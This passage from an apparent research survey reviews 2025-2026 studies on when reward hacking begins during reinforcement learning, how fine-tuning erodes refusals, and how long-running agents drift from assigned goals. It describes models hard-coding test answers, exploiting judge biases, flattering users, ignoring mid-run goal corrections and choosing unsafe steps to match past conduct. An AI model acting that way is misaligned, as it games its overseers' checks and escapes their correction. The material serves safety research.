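SimHack ignores the network's weights. It keeps three probabilities for each problem, one for each label, and estimates their starting values by sampling from the untrained model. At each simulated step, it takes the problems that the recipe schedules, draws attempts at random from their probabilities, and updates the probabilities for all problems:

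S(t+1) ∝ α(B) ⊙ S(t) + β(B)

S is the table of probabilities, and B is the batch of attempts just drawn. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and ∝ means rescaling so that each problem's probabilities add up to 1. The α term strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The β term adds new ones, so a hack on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. The simulator learns both terms from real runs.

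The update changes the log-ratios between the labels. Suppose a problem starts at 1% hacking, 20% correct and 79% other. Adding 2 to the log-ratio for hacking multiplies its weight by e^2 (about 7.4), and rescaling the weights to total 100% gives a hacking rate of 6.9%. The simple growth model is roughly the special case in which every step adds 0.05 to this log-ratio on every problem. SimHack improves on that model by letting the amount depend on what happened in the batch.

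Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model under a single recipe, then forecast eight recipes for the larger model and compared the forecasts with real runs. SimHack's forecasts of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. The larger error reflects how much the onset varies between repeats. SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 against 0.67 for the five-run estimates. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

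The result is less impressive for safety purposes. A cautious developer cares less about the median than about the step by which a fifth of runs have started reward hacking. For that step, SimHack barely beat the five real runs, at 7.9% against 8.3% on a score that penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates.

For censored runs, which never reach the 50% threshold, Deng and colleagues enter the last training step as the onset. Both methods have an error of exactly zero for the recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached the threshold and both methods returned the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

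The forecasts were still good enough to improve training. Deng and colleagues simulated many orderings of the same problems, chose four hand-designed ones that looked promising, and tested them in real runs. Hacking set in 96.6% later on average than under four standard orderings, so hacking that normally set in at step 100 would instead set in at about step 197. The rate of correct, honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

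Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks. Making more attempts per problem could also cause hacking to start earlier, since rare hacks would turn up sooner.

The β values also indicate which problems spread hacking to others. The highest-ranked problem was to count the ways to colour a grid. In a typical hack, the program returned stored answers for the three example grids and zero for everything else. Such hard-coding was rare at first compared with ordinary wrong answers, but it eventually dominated training.

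### Why the starting rate isn't enough

Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate could take substantially longer to reach the onset. Prime Intellect found the initial rate informative. The results are compatible because Prime Intellect changed the hidden word and kept the model and training settings fixed, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different starting models and training recipes.

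In the growth model, a hack that starts out rarer can become common first if it grows faster. If a hack starts at 1% and its odds multiply by e^0.03 per step, it reaches 50% at step 153. If it starts at 0.1% and its odds multiply by e^0.05 per step, it reaches 50% at step 138.

Prime Intellect's other experiments support the same conclusion. With the word "silver" and a writing task with explicit rules, the time to 50% ranged from 38 to 77 steps depending only on how the visible task was set up and scored. Hacking was fastest when the visible reward was out of reach and slowest when the model could keep improving on it. An extra rule against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, encouraged the hack because it made the visible task harder. Each setting has only one figure, so a gap of a few steps could be noise. Even so, measuring only how often a model hacks before training misses much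 of what determines the onset.

SimHack needs more information than that, which limits where it applies. Deng and colleagues knew both loopholes and could detect the hacks automatically. Their reference runs had to contain hacking for the simulator to learn how it grows, so the method can't forecast hacking through a loophole that nobody has found. The new recipes also drew on the same pool of problems as the reference runs.

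Both models belong to the Qwen3 family, which may be unusual. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get hacking to emerge through reinforcement learning, and suggests that Qwen3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments. If families differ this much, a simulator fitted to one could wrongly predict when hacking will begin in another.

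### Onset when a language model is the judge

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no tests that a program can run. Developers often use a second language model, the judge, to score each answer against a written list of criteria (a rubric). The trained model can then exploit the judge's biases. Developers can't easily tell when this starts, because nobody sees the true quality of the answers and the shift may be gradual.

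Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge gave a score without the bias, and a second judge added up to 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They trained Qwen3 4B on the total but recorded the two parts separately.

Their definition of the onset combines two signals:

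- the average gap between the total score and the clean score
- the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules

They smoothed both signals over five steps and looked for the first step at which both exceeded their thresholds. To avoid relying on one arbitrary choice, they repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds, combining a gap of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 with a share of 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. The most frequent result is the onset, and the earliest and latest results give a range. As a check, five of the team labelled 120 answers without knowing the training step, and at least three agreed on every answer.

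| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Following instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

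Onset varied by a factor of seven across runs with the same model and bonus size. Wang and colleagues relate this to the odds ratio in the last column, which they measured in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Training for real quality then also makes the feature more frequent, which helps the hack start sooner. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training on the clean score discouraged it at first. Each row is a single run, and six runs are too few to establish a formula, but the early and late groups are far apart. The pattern also held in representative runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

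The fixed format spread more slowly than the other features. In most runs, the feature became at least 40% more prevalent within 100 steps of the onset, but the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of top-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. This is probably because the model had difficulty producing it. When asked directly for the format, the model succeeded in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features. When a hack spreads this slowly, the choice of threshold alone can move the onset by 142 steps.

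Although the reward hacking appeared late, it left the model with a lower score on a health benchmark than it had before training. The model scored 42.8 before training, 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus, and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

### Lasting plateaus and runs stopped too early

A training run that shows no reward hacking may have ended before the hack took over, and the most direct way to find out is to keep training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using coding tasks with the same run_tests() loophole. On their standard problems, where Qwen3 4B started with a 20% success rate, all ten runs without a monitor turned to hacking within 400 steps. On easier problems, where it started at 49%, only six of ten did, and hacking set in about 70 steps later on average.

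Given the delay, the other four runs might only have needed more time to start hacking. Wong and colleagues therefore extended training on the easier problems to 800 steps, and hacking rates stayed almost the same. If each clean run had the same 60% chance of starting to hack in the second 400 steps as in the first, all four would have stayed clean only about 3% of the time. But four runs can't rule out a smaller risk. If each had a 30% chance, all four would stay clean about a quarter of the time.

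The plateau could last because a hack in this environment earns no more reward than a correct program, so it has no advantage on problems the model has learned to solve. Prime Intellect's hidden word, by contrast, earned extra reward even when the rest of the answer was perfect. When the visible task there was made trivially easy, hacking appeared earlier, at step 47 instead of step 58. Before relying on easy tasks to prevent hacking, a developer should therefore check whether the hack still adds reward when the model can already do the task honestly.

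A falling learning rate can also produce a plateau that looks permanent. Wong and colleagues' standard schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve. Suppose growth in the simple model is proportional to the learning rate, which falls to zero along this curve over 200 steps. The log-odds then rise by 5, and the hacking rate levels off at about 13%. At a constant learning rate, the log-odds would rise by 10, and the hacking rate would pass 50% at step 138. Extending the run at a learning rate near zero would barely change the hacking rate, but a later round of training at the full rate could restart the growth. The 800-step result is therefore stronger evidence of stability if the learning rate stayed high during the extension.

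Two of the eight settings that Wang and colleagues tried never produced hacking. These were blessing phrases when following instructions and the fixed format in health answers. They suspect that these features were so rare that the model needed more steps to find them. If so, the two runs were censored, meaning that they ended before hacking could appear, and they don't show that the settings are safe. The "Tuesday" run more clearly ended too early, since it had reached 47.7% at step 100 and was still climbing when training stopped.

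When extending a run is too expensive, counts of rare hacks can help estimate whether a plateau will last. Training already produces hundreds of attempts per step, and an automatic detector can check all of them instead of a small sample. The count should include failed attempts to hack, because these may become more common before successful ones do. If the count keeps growing from a low level, the run is probably on the early part of the growth curve. If it stays level for many steps while the learning rate is high enough to keep changing the model, that is better evidence that the plateau will last.

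## Safety lost through fine-tuning and repeated updates

After a developer releases a model, customers often fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset, so that it writes code in a house style or answers medical questions. Many do this several times. Reward hacking requires a loophole that earns reward, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nothing in the new data rewards bad behaviour.

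In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that chat models complied with more harmful requests after training on ordinary instruction data, and that as few as ten harmful examples could break their safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), also led by Qi, traced part of this weakness to the first few tokens of a reply. Safety training mostly teaches a model to start with a refusal, so new data that changes how replies start can undo it.

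Ji, Wang and colleagues gave a broader explanation, called elasticity, in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). A model sees far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so further training tends to pull it back towards its pretrained behaviour. Larger models reverted faster at first.

A developer cannot work out from any of this how many steps or updates a refusal rate will hold for. Research from 2026 has begun to address that question.

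### Why an unrelated update can reach the refusals

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why fine-tuning a model on maths problems often weakens its refusals. This is surprising because safety seems to depend on only a few directions in the space of a model's weights, where a direction is a particular combination of weight changes. If a model has three billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random update would have, on average, only one three-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Fine-tuning on maths problems should therefore leave refusals intact.

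One explanation of how fine-tuning erodes safety has three conditions. First, safety is sharply curved along a few sensitive directions, so a small movement of the weights along them does a lot of damage. Second, the initial fine-tuning update is nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to those directions. Third, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss (how its slope changes as the weights move) bends later updates towards them.

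An example with two weights shows how this works. Let x be a weight that doesn't affect safety and y one that does, both starting at zero. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, where c is the strength of the coupling between them. Training moves each weight downhill:

dx/dt = 1 + cy and dy/dt = cx

At the start dy/dt is zero, so the first update doesn't touch y at all. But x soon grows roughly as t, which makes y speed up, and y reaches about ct²/2. If moving y costs ½λy² in safety, where λ is the sharpness of the curve, then

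safety loss ≈ λc²t⁴/8

The same argument holds for many weights. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, the weights after a short time t have moved by about −tg + ½t²Hg. The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second can have one. If it does, displacement in those directions grows as t², and the loss of safety grows as the square of that, t⁴. If the first update already overlaps with the sensitive directions, displacement grows as t and the loss of safety as t².

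| Step | Safety loss, first update orthogonal (t⁴) | Safety loss, first update overlapping (t²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The loss here is the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal response. A loss of 0.01 lowers that response's typical probability by 1%, and a loss of 0.81 lowers it by 56%. If a developer measures a loss of 0.01 at step 100 and can tolerate up to 0.25, the loss reaches that limit at step 500 under the t² law and at about step 224 under the t⁴ law.

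The t⁴ result is a lower bound for early training, so safety may decline faster. It assumes that the model starts optimal on the safety behaviour and that training follows the gradient smoothly. The number of training steps can be used as t only while the learning rate is constant. The approximation also holds only for small movements, so it may not apply to a loss as large as 0.81.

The proof also has a gap, because it allows an error term of order t³, which outweighs t⁴ when t is very small and could cancel the predicted loss. In the two-weight example, suppose the safe settings lie along the curve y = cx²/2 instead of the line y = 0. All three conditions still hold at the start, but the training path now almost follows the safe curve, and the loss grows only as t⁸. The quartic law therefore needs the further assumption that the safe region doesn't bend along with the path.

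### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on small Qwen and Llama models. First, they measured how sharply the models' safe answers responded to changes in the weights, and found that a few directions did account for most of the sensitivity. Second, they computed an overlap score for models fine-tuned on seven datasets:

overlap score = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

ΔW is the change in the weights, compressed by a random projection, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures the sensitivity in each direction. A high score means fine-tuning moved the weights far in directions that matter for safety.

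When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the score mostly separated damaging datasets, such as bad medical advice, from benign ones. It failed to flag one set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected because training on them makes models more harmful. Fine-tuning on that set raised the Llama model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a five-point scale. The score also tracked harmfulness much less clearly under LoRA, a very common form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

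The score is calculated from the weight changes in a finished run, so it can flag a risky model before anyone tests its behaviour, but it can't flag a risky dataset before training. Springer and colleagues suggest estimating the coupling in advance to do that, though they found the calculation would take too much computation to carry out.

The experiments did not measure the exponent, because they compared models only before and after fine-tuning, and two points can't distinguish t⁴ from t². The results also do not establish the paper's claim that damage is inevitable when the three conditions hold. After training on 100 maths problems, harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42 in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model but stayed at 1.10 in the Llama model trained with LoRA.

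In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring the time course of safety loss during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a model on harmful data and recorded which way its weights moved, calling this the danger direction. Then they fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 harmless instructions and tracked its safety score and its movement in the danger direction.

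Qwen3-8B's safety score fell from about 5 to 4 during most of the movement, then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. The same two phases appeared in most of the six combinations of model and dataset, but Llama 3.1's score declined more evenly on one of the two datasets.

A slow start followed by a collapse matches a t⁴ curve, but the movement fits the theory less well. Under the quartic law, displacement in the sensitive directions should start slowly and speed up, whereas movement in the danger direction was fastest at the start. This doesn't refute the law, because the danger direction isn't the same as the sensitive directions. The pattern fits at least as well with the "safety basin" that Peng and colleagues described in 2024, a region of weight space in which safety hardly changes until the weights cross its edge. On either account, a tester can't predict later safety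 by extending a small early decline in a straight line.

### Several updates in a row

A customer who fine-tunes a model for one purpose often fine-tunes it again for another. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in sequence, trying all six orders. The tasks were completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. After each task they sent the model 240 harmful requests and counted how many it complied with. Before this training, Llama-3-8B complied with 5.8%.

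| Order of tasks (Llama-3-8B) | After first task | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 30.4% | 30.4% | 43.3% |
| Science, summaries, code | 10.4% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Summaries, code, science | 28.7% | 30.4% | 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 30.4% | 34.6% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, science, code | 28.7% | 38.8% | 24.6% |
| Science, code, summaries | 10.4% | 22.1% | 27.9% |

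Every task order left the model less safe than it began. Mistral-7B also became less safe, complying with 52.1% of harmful requests originally and 57.9% to 76.2% at the end, depending on the order. Three rounds of training on code alone raised Llama's compliance rate by 22.9 percentage points, so safety can decline even when the tasks don't vary.

The number of updates does not reliably predict how much safety is lost here. All six Llama models were trained on the same 15,000 examples in different orders, yet their final rates ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the range. Science questions added 5 points when they came first and 13 or 22 points when they came last. A customer who tested the science data on a fresh model would have badly underestimated its effect on a model already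 updated twice.

The decline isn't always steady either. In one task order, the final update, on code, lowered Llama's compliance rate by 14 points. But a safety claim that allowed at most 10% compliance would have failed at the first update in all six sequences, though in two of them by only a single request.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, measured the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat over five successive updates, on medicine, law, code, finance and science. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias. The score started at 91.4 and fell by 13, 17 and 18 points over the first three updates, then by 11 and 8. Someone who assumed after the third update that the score would keep falling by 18 points each time would have predicted about 8 after the fifth, but the actual score was 24.9. Guo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a floor, since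 even a badly damaged model still refuses some requests.

Order made little difference in their experiments, where the final score stayed between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of the first three domains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used different tasks, models and measures, so it isn't clear why order mattered so much more in their study. Until someone finds out, a developer can't assume that a result for one sequence of updates applies to another.

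### Replaying safety examples

The most direct way to make refusals last is replay, which mixes safety examples into each new round of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two forms of replay. Both used the same 500 safety examples (350 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that looked suspicious) alongside each task's 5,000 examples.

In supervised replay, the model trains on a written refusal for each harmful request and a written helpful reply for each of the other examples. In distillation, it learns to reproduce the original model's probabilities for each possible next token. The table shows averages over three task orders. "Harmless requests refused" is measured on a benchmark of difficult cases that resemble harmful requests.

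| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

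Supervised replay made both models safer than they were originally, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a customer who checked only those scores would not have noticed these refusals. Making half the safety examples harmful and half harmless lowered the mistaken refusals by 11 to 15 points in the two orders tested, but raised compliance with harmful requests by 1 to 6 points.

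Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Distillation is therefore a natural choice when an existing test result needs to stay valid. Supervised replay suits a model whose original safety was poor, but it changes the model's behaviour, so the old test results no longer apply.

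Replay doesn't always work this well. Guo and colleagues used a similar share of safety data, 10% of each training set, but the safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after three updates. They used different safety examples and a broader score, and either could explain the difference.

### Anchoring the sensitive directions

Guo and colleagues' method, SafeAnchor, uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the LoRA weights that matter most for safety, then removes most of each update's movement in those directions. A second term in the training objective penalises changes in the model's answers to safety-related prompts. After training on each domain, the method checks refusals on 200 held-out requests and runs a short repair if the refusal rate has dropped by more than 5%.

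These scores can be used to estimate how long a safety claim will hold. Suppose the claim requires the model to keep at least 90% of its original score, which means staying above 82.3.

| Method | Score after each of five updates | Updates survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7, 24.9 | 0 |
| 10% safety data | 82.5, 73.8, 64.8, 57.2, 50.9 | 1 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4, 81.6 | 4 |

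SafeAnchor slows the decline to about two points per update but doesn't stop it, so the claim still expires. It adds about 18% to the computing time of each training step, takes about 12 minutes per domain to find the directions, and lowers task performance by 1.3 points after three domains.

In their theory of curved paths, Springer and colleagues predict that blocking a fixed set of directions protects a model only for a while, because the sensitive directions shift as it trains. After three updates, the score was 85.2 when Guo and colleagues recalculated the directions after each domain and 80.1 when they did not. The directions therefore do seem to shift, although even the outdated ones gave most of the protection over three updates.

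### Choosing which examples to train on

Replay and anchoring both need a set of safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do without one by leaving out the training examples that do the most damage. They calculate each example's gradient, which determines how far that example would move the weights, and train on the 20% of examples whose gradients are closest to the median size.

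Researchers fine-tuned three models on four tasks in sequence and averaged compliance with harmful requests over the four stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 36.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 31.1% with a random 20% of the data, and 10.2% with the 20% chosen by their selection method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method lowered the average from 44.2% to 18.3%. Average task performance was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning or better, but the method needs 51% more computation. Because the figures are averages over the sequence, they don't show whether safety was still falling at the end.

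The examples with the largest gradients were mostly harmless questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. A chat model would normally give a long reply, so a one-word target forces a large change. Bach and colleagues also found that training on these examples moved the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, as elasticity predicts. Limiting gradient size without removing the examples helped much less, and average compliance was still 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

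Gradient size may not be the best guide to risk, however. Wang and colleagues scored each example by whether it pushes the weights more towards the danger direction than a corresponding safety direction. They divided the examples into five groups by score and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each. From the riskiest group to the safest, the copies complied with 71%, 29%, 10%, 7% and 3% of harmful requests. When the scores also depended on gradient size, short answers ranked too high and the figures became 13%, 32%, 41%, 17% and 1%.

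This scoring requires first training a deliberately harmful model to find the danger direction. But scores from the 8-billion-parameter model also ranked the groups correctly for a model four times its size, so a developer could do that work on a small model.

### Refusals that are harder to overwrite

A developer can also prepare for later updates during the original safety training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) that stock refusals are easy to lose because they have little connection with the rest of what a model has learned. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests opened with the same five words.

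In one experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. Both required large changes to the model. The gradient for a fixed refusal was eight times as large as for a natural reply to the particular request.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to explain what was harmful about each request, and compared them with models trained on stock refusals. They then trained all the models further on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge model rated as harmful.

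| Model | Stock refusals: before and after further training | Natural replies: before and after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3%, 74.8% | 28.8%, 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9%, 86.5% | 10.5%, 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9%, 79.8% | 35.1%, 60.6% |

Natural replies left every model safer at the end than stock refusals did, but most harmful requests still succeeded. Much of the advantage came from models starting out safer rather than losing safety more slowly. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose by 30 points with natural replies and by 26 with stock refusals. Only Llama-3-8B lost safety much more slowly with natural replies, with a rise of 26 points instead of 38.

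With this method, Llama-3-8B refused harmless requests about as often as before. The main drawback is the work of preparing the replies, because the model that writes them tends to give stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues had to use jailbreaks, prompts that get around safety training, to make it explain the harm instead.

### Agents that change themselves

Some agents update themselves while in use by saving lessons from past tasks, writing tools for later use, revising their workflows or training on their own results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues used the term "misevolution" for the harmful form of this process. They found that an agent could become less safe as it built up memories, and that agents introduced security flaws through tools they had made and reused.

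The methods above offer little protection against changes to memory or tools, because they all work by controlling how the weights change. An agent can behave differently next month even if its model's weights never change. Each lesson it saves to memory is a small update, which usually takes effect without a release that would prompt someone to retest. An agent that saves one lesson per task and completes 50 tasks a day goes through 50 configurations a day, so results from a morning test may not describe the agent by the afternoon.

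A well-documented failure in a deployed product followed periodic training on user feedback rather than continuous self-modification. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became more flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual pre-release tests had good results, but none of them specifically measured flattery.

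## Drift in the goals and conduct of long-running agents

An agent's behaviour can change during a single run even if its weights don't change. Before each action, the underlying model reads its context, which contains its instructions, earlier actions and tool results. The context grows with every step, so at step 500 the model is responding to a very different text than at step 5.

As an agent runs, its own past actions make up more and more of the text it reads, and language models tend to continue the patterns they read. Its instructions lie further back and make up a smaller share of the text. In a longer run, the agent also meets more situations, including obstacles that it could get past only by breaking a rule.

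*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of a model's own past mistakes. The models kept a running total, looking up one number per turn in a list, and their error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with a history of the same length and varied the share of wrong answers in it. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Smaller models also got worse with a flawless history, so length has an effect of its own. In the largest models, length alone lowered accuracy very little over 100 turns, but past mistakes still lowered it. Errors in the history did not affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

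Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether agents keep following early instructions as a conversation gets longer. Agents read eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging job and later wrote a long report. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time when the report came at turn 5, but only 33% of the time at turn 16. It included a required incident number 100% of the time at both points. One possible reason is that every compliant reply adds another copy of the incident number for the model to imitate, while the absence of bullet points is a less conspicuous pattern to copy.

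Gamage estimates that compliance with the ban fell below 50% at turn 10.6, with a 95% interval from turn 5.0 to turn 16.7. Across all the trials, the number of tokens in the context predicted failures but the number of turns did not, so tokens would be the better measure of how long compliance lasts here. However, the amount of text may not be the main cause. In two other models, adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools weakened compliance, and neutral descriptions of similar length had at most about two fifths of that effect. Gemma 4 31B kept nearly all the rules throughout. Whether compliance with safety rules would decline at the same rate as compliance with formatting rules is untested.

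### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goals directly by having agents manage the portfolio of a fictional investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, and each stock served either that goal or a competing one, such as profit. In one setting, the agent also received news articles and emails that argued for the competing goal but did not order a change. In another, the agent had instructions to pursue profit first, as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and to switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size.

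Their main score compares each run with a baseline run that has no pressure and no switch:

drift through action = (share of budget spent on goal-aligned stocks in the baseline run) − (the same share in the test run)

If the agent spends 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is 0.2. Negative results count as zero. A second score, drift through inaction, measures how much of the final portfolio is stocks the agent should have sold after the switch.

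All four models drifted under pressure. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the assigned goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the agent emphatically that the assigned goal was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift.

The same emphasis was not enough when the agent had to switch goals. The longer an agent spent pursuing profit, the worse it was at returning to emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through action in 240 runs, some of which included 64 quarters of profit-seeking and more than 90,000 tokens before the switch. Agents were generally more likely to keep old profit stocks than to buy new ones, so a monitor that checked only new purchases would have missed much of the drift.

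To test whether distance from the instructions caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. This kept the instructions just as far back but removed any record of profit-seeking from the context. Drift was much lower in almost every case. They then restored the messages the agent had originally received and replaced all its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of random replies.

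Arike and colleagues conclude that agents drift mainly because they match the pattern of their earlier behaviour. They call the evidence from the random strings only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. Another reason for caution is that an agent that copies gibberish can't use the trading tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

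### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents continue the patterns in their history, a reliable model might go wrong after taking over from an unreliable one. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with newer models in the same trading simulation. When these models started afresh with a profit goal and faced pressure to cut emissions, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters.

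The team then gave each model the history of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. When the inherited history contained a 32-quarter phase with a different goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

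Some of this drift came from stocks already in the portfolio. Menon and colleagues measure drift by the money currently invested in the wrong stocks, including stocks the previous agent bought. After the long phase with a different goal, most models put each new budget into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. The team counts this as drift because the instructions required the entire budget to serve the goal. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly stated that existing holdings were part of the budget.

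A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 quarters. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. An operator who corrects an agent's instructions mid-run therefore needs to check that the correction has taken effect.

Inherited drift was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the assigned goal was to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Among models given the history of a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted under pressure to rank patients by medical need, only Qwen3-235B kept a notable part of the drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less confusing than running a fund. The size of the effect elsewhere is hard to predict from two environments and a handful of histories, but a test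 that starts every agent with an empty history can't detect it.

### Rules that conflict with a model's values

How long an agent keeps to a rule also depends on what the rule requires. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in sessions of 12 requests, with a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Half of the experiments included code comments in favour of the other value.

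When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini never broke the rule at the first request but broke it in every run by the ninth. It followed the reverse rule, which put security first, much more consistently. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped following a rule that favoured useful data over privacy, but almost never stopped following one that protected privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 did the opposite and broke the privacy rule under pressure. How long a rule lasts in one model is therefore weak evidence about a different rule, or about the same rule in a different model.

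Saebo and colleagues shuffled the 12 requests between runs, so the rise in violations can't be due to harder requests coming later. But an agent at the ninth request had also read more comments than one at the first, so the study can't separate the effect of a longer session from the effect of more arguments. Each experiment had only ten runs, and some violations in sessions without hostile comments may have been simple mistakes.

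### Past misconduct in the log

An agent's log of past actions may include harmful ones, taken by the agent itself or by another model. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios, each with three past decisions and four possible next steps, two safe and two unsafe. When all three past decisions were harmful, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose an unsafe step under neutral instructions. When the instructions also called for consistency with past conduct, these models chose unsafe steps in 91% to 98% of scenarios.

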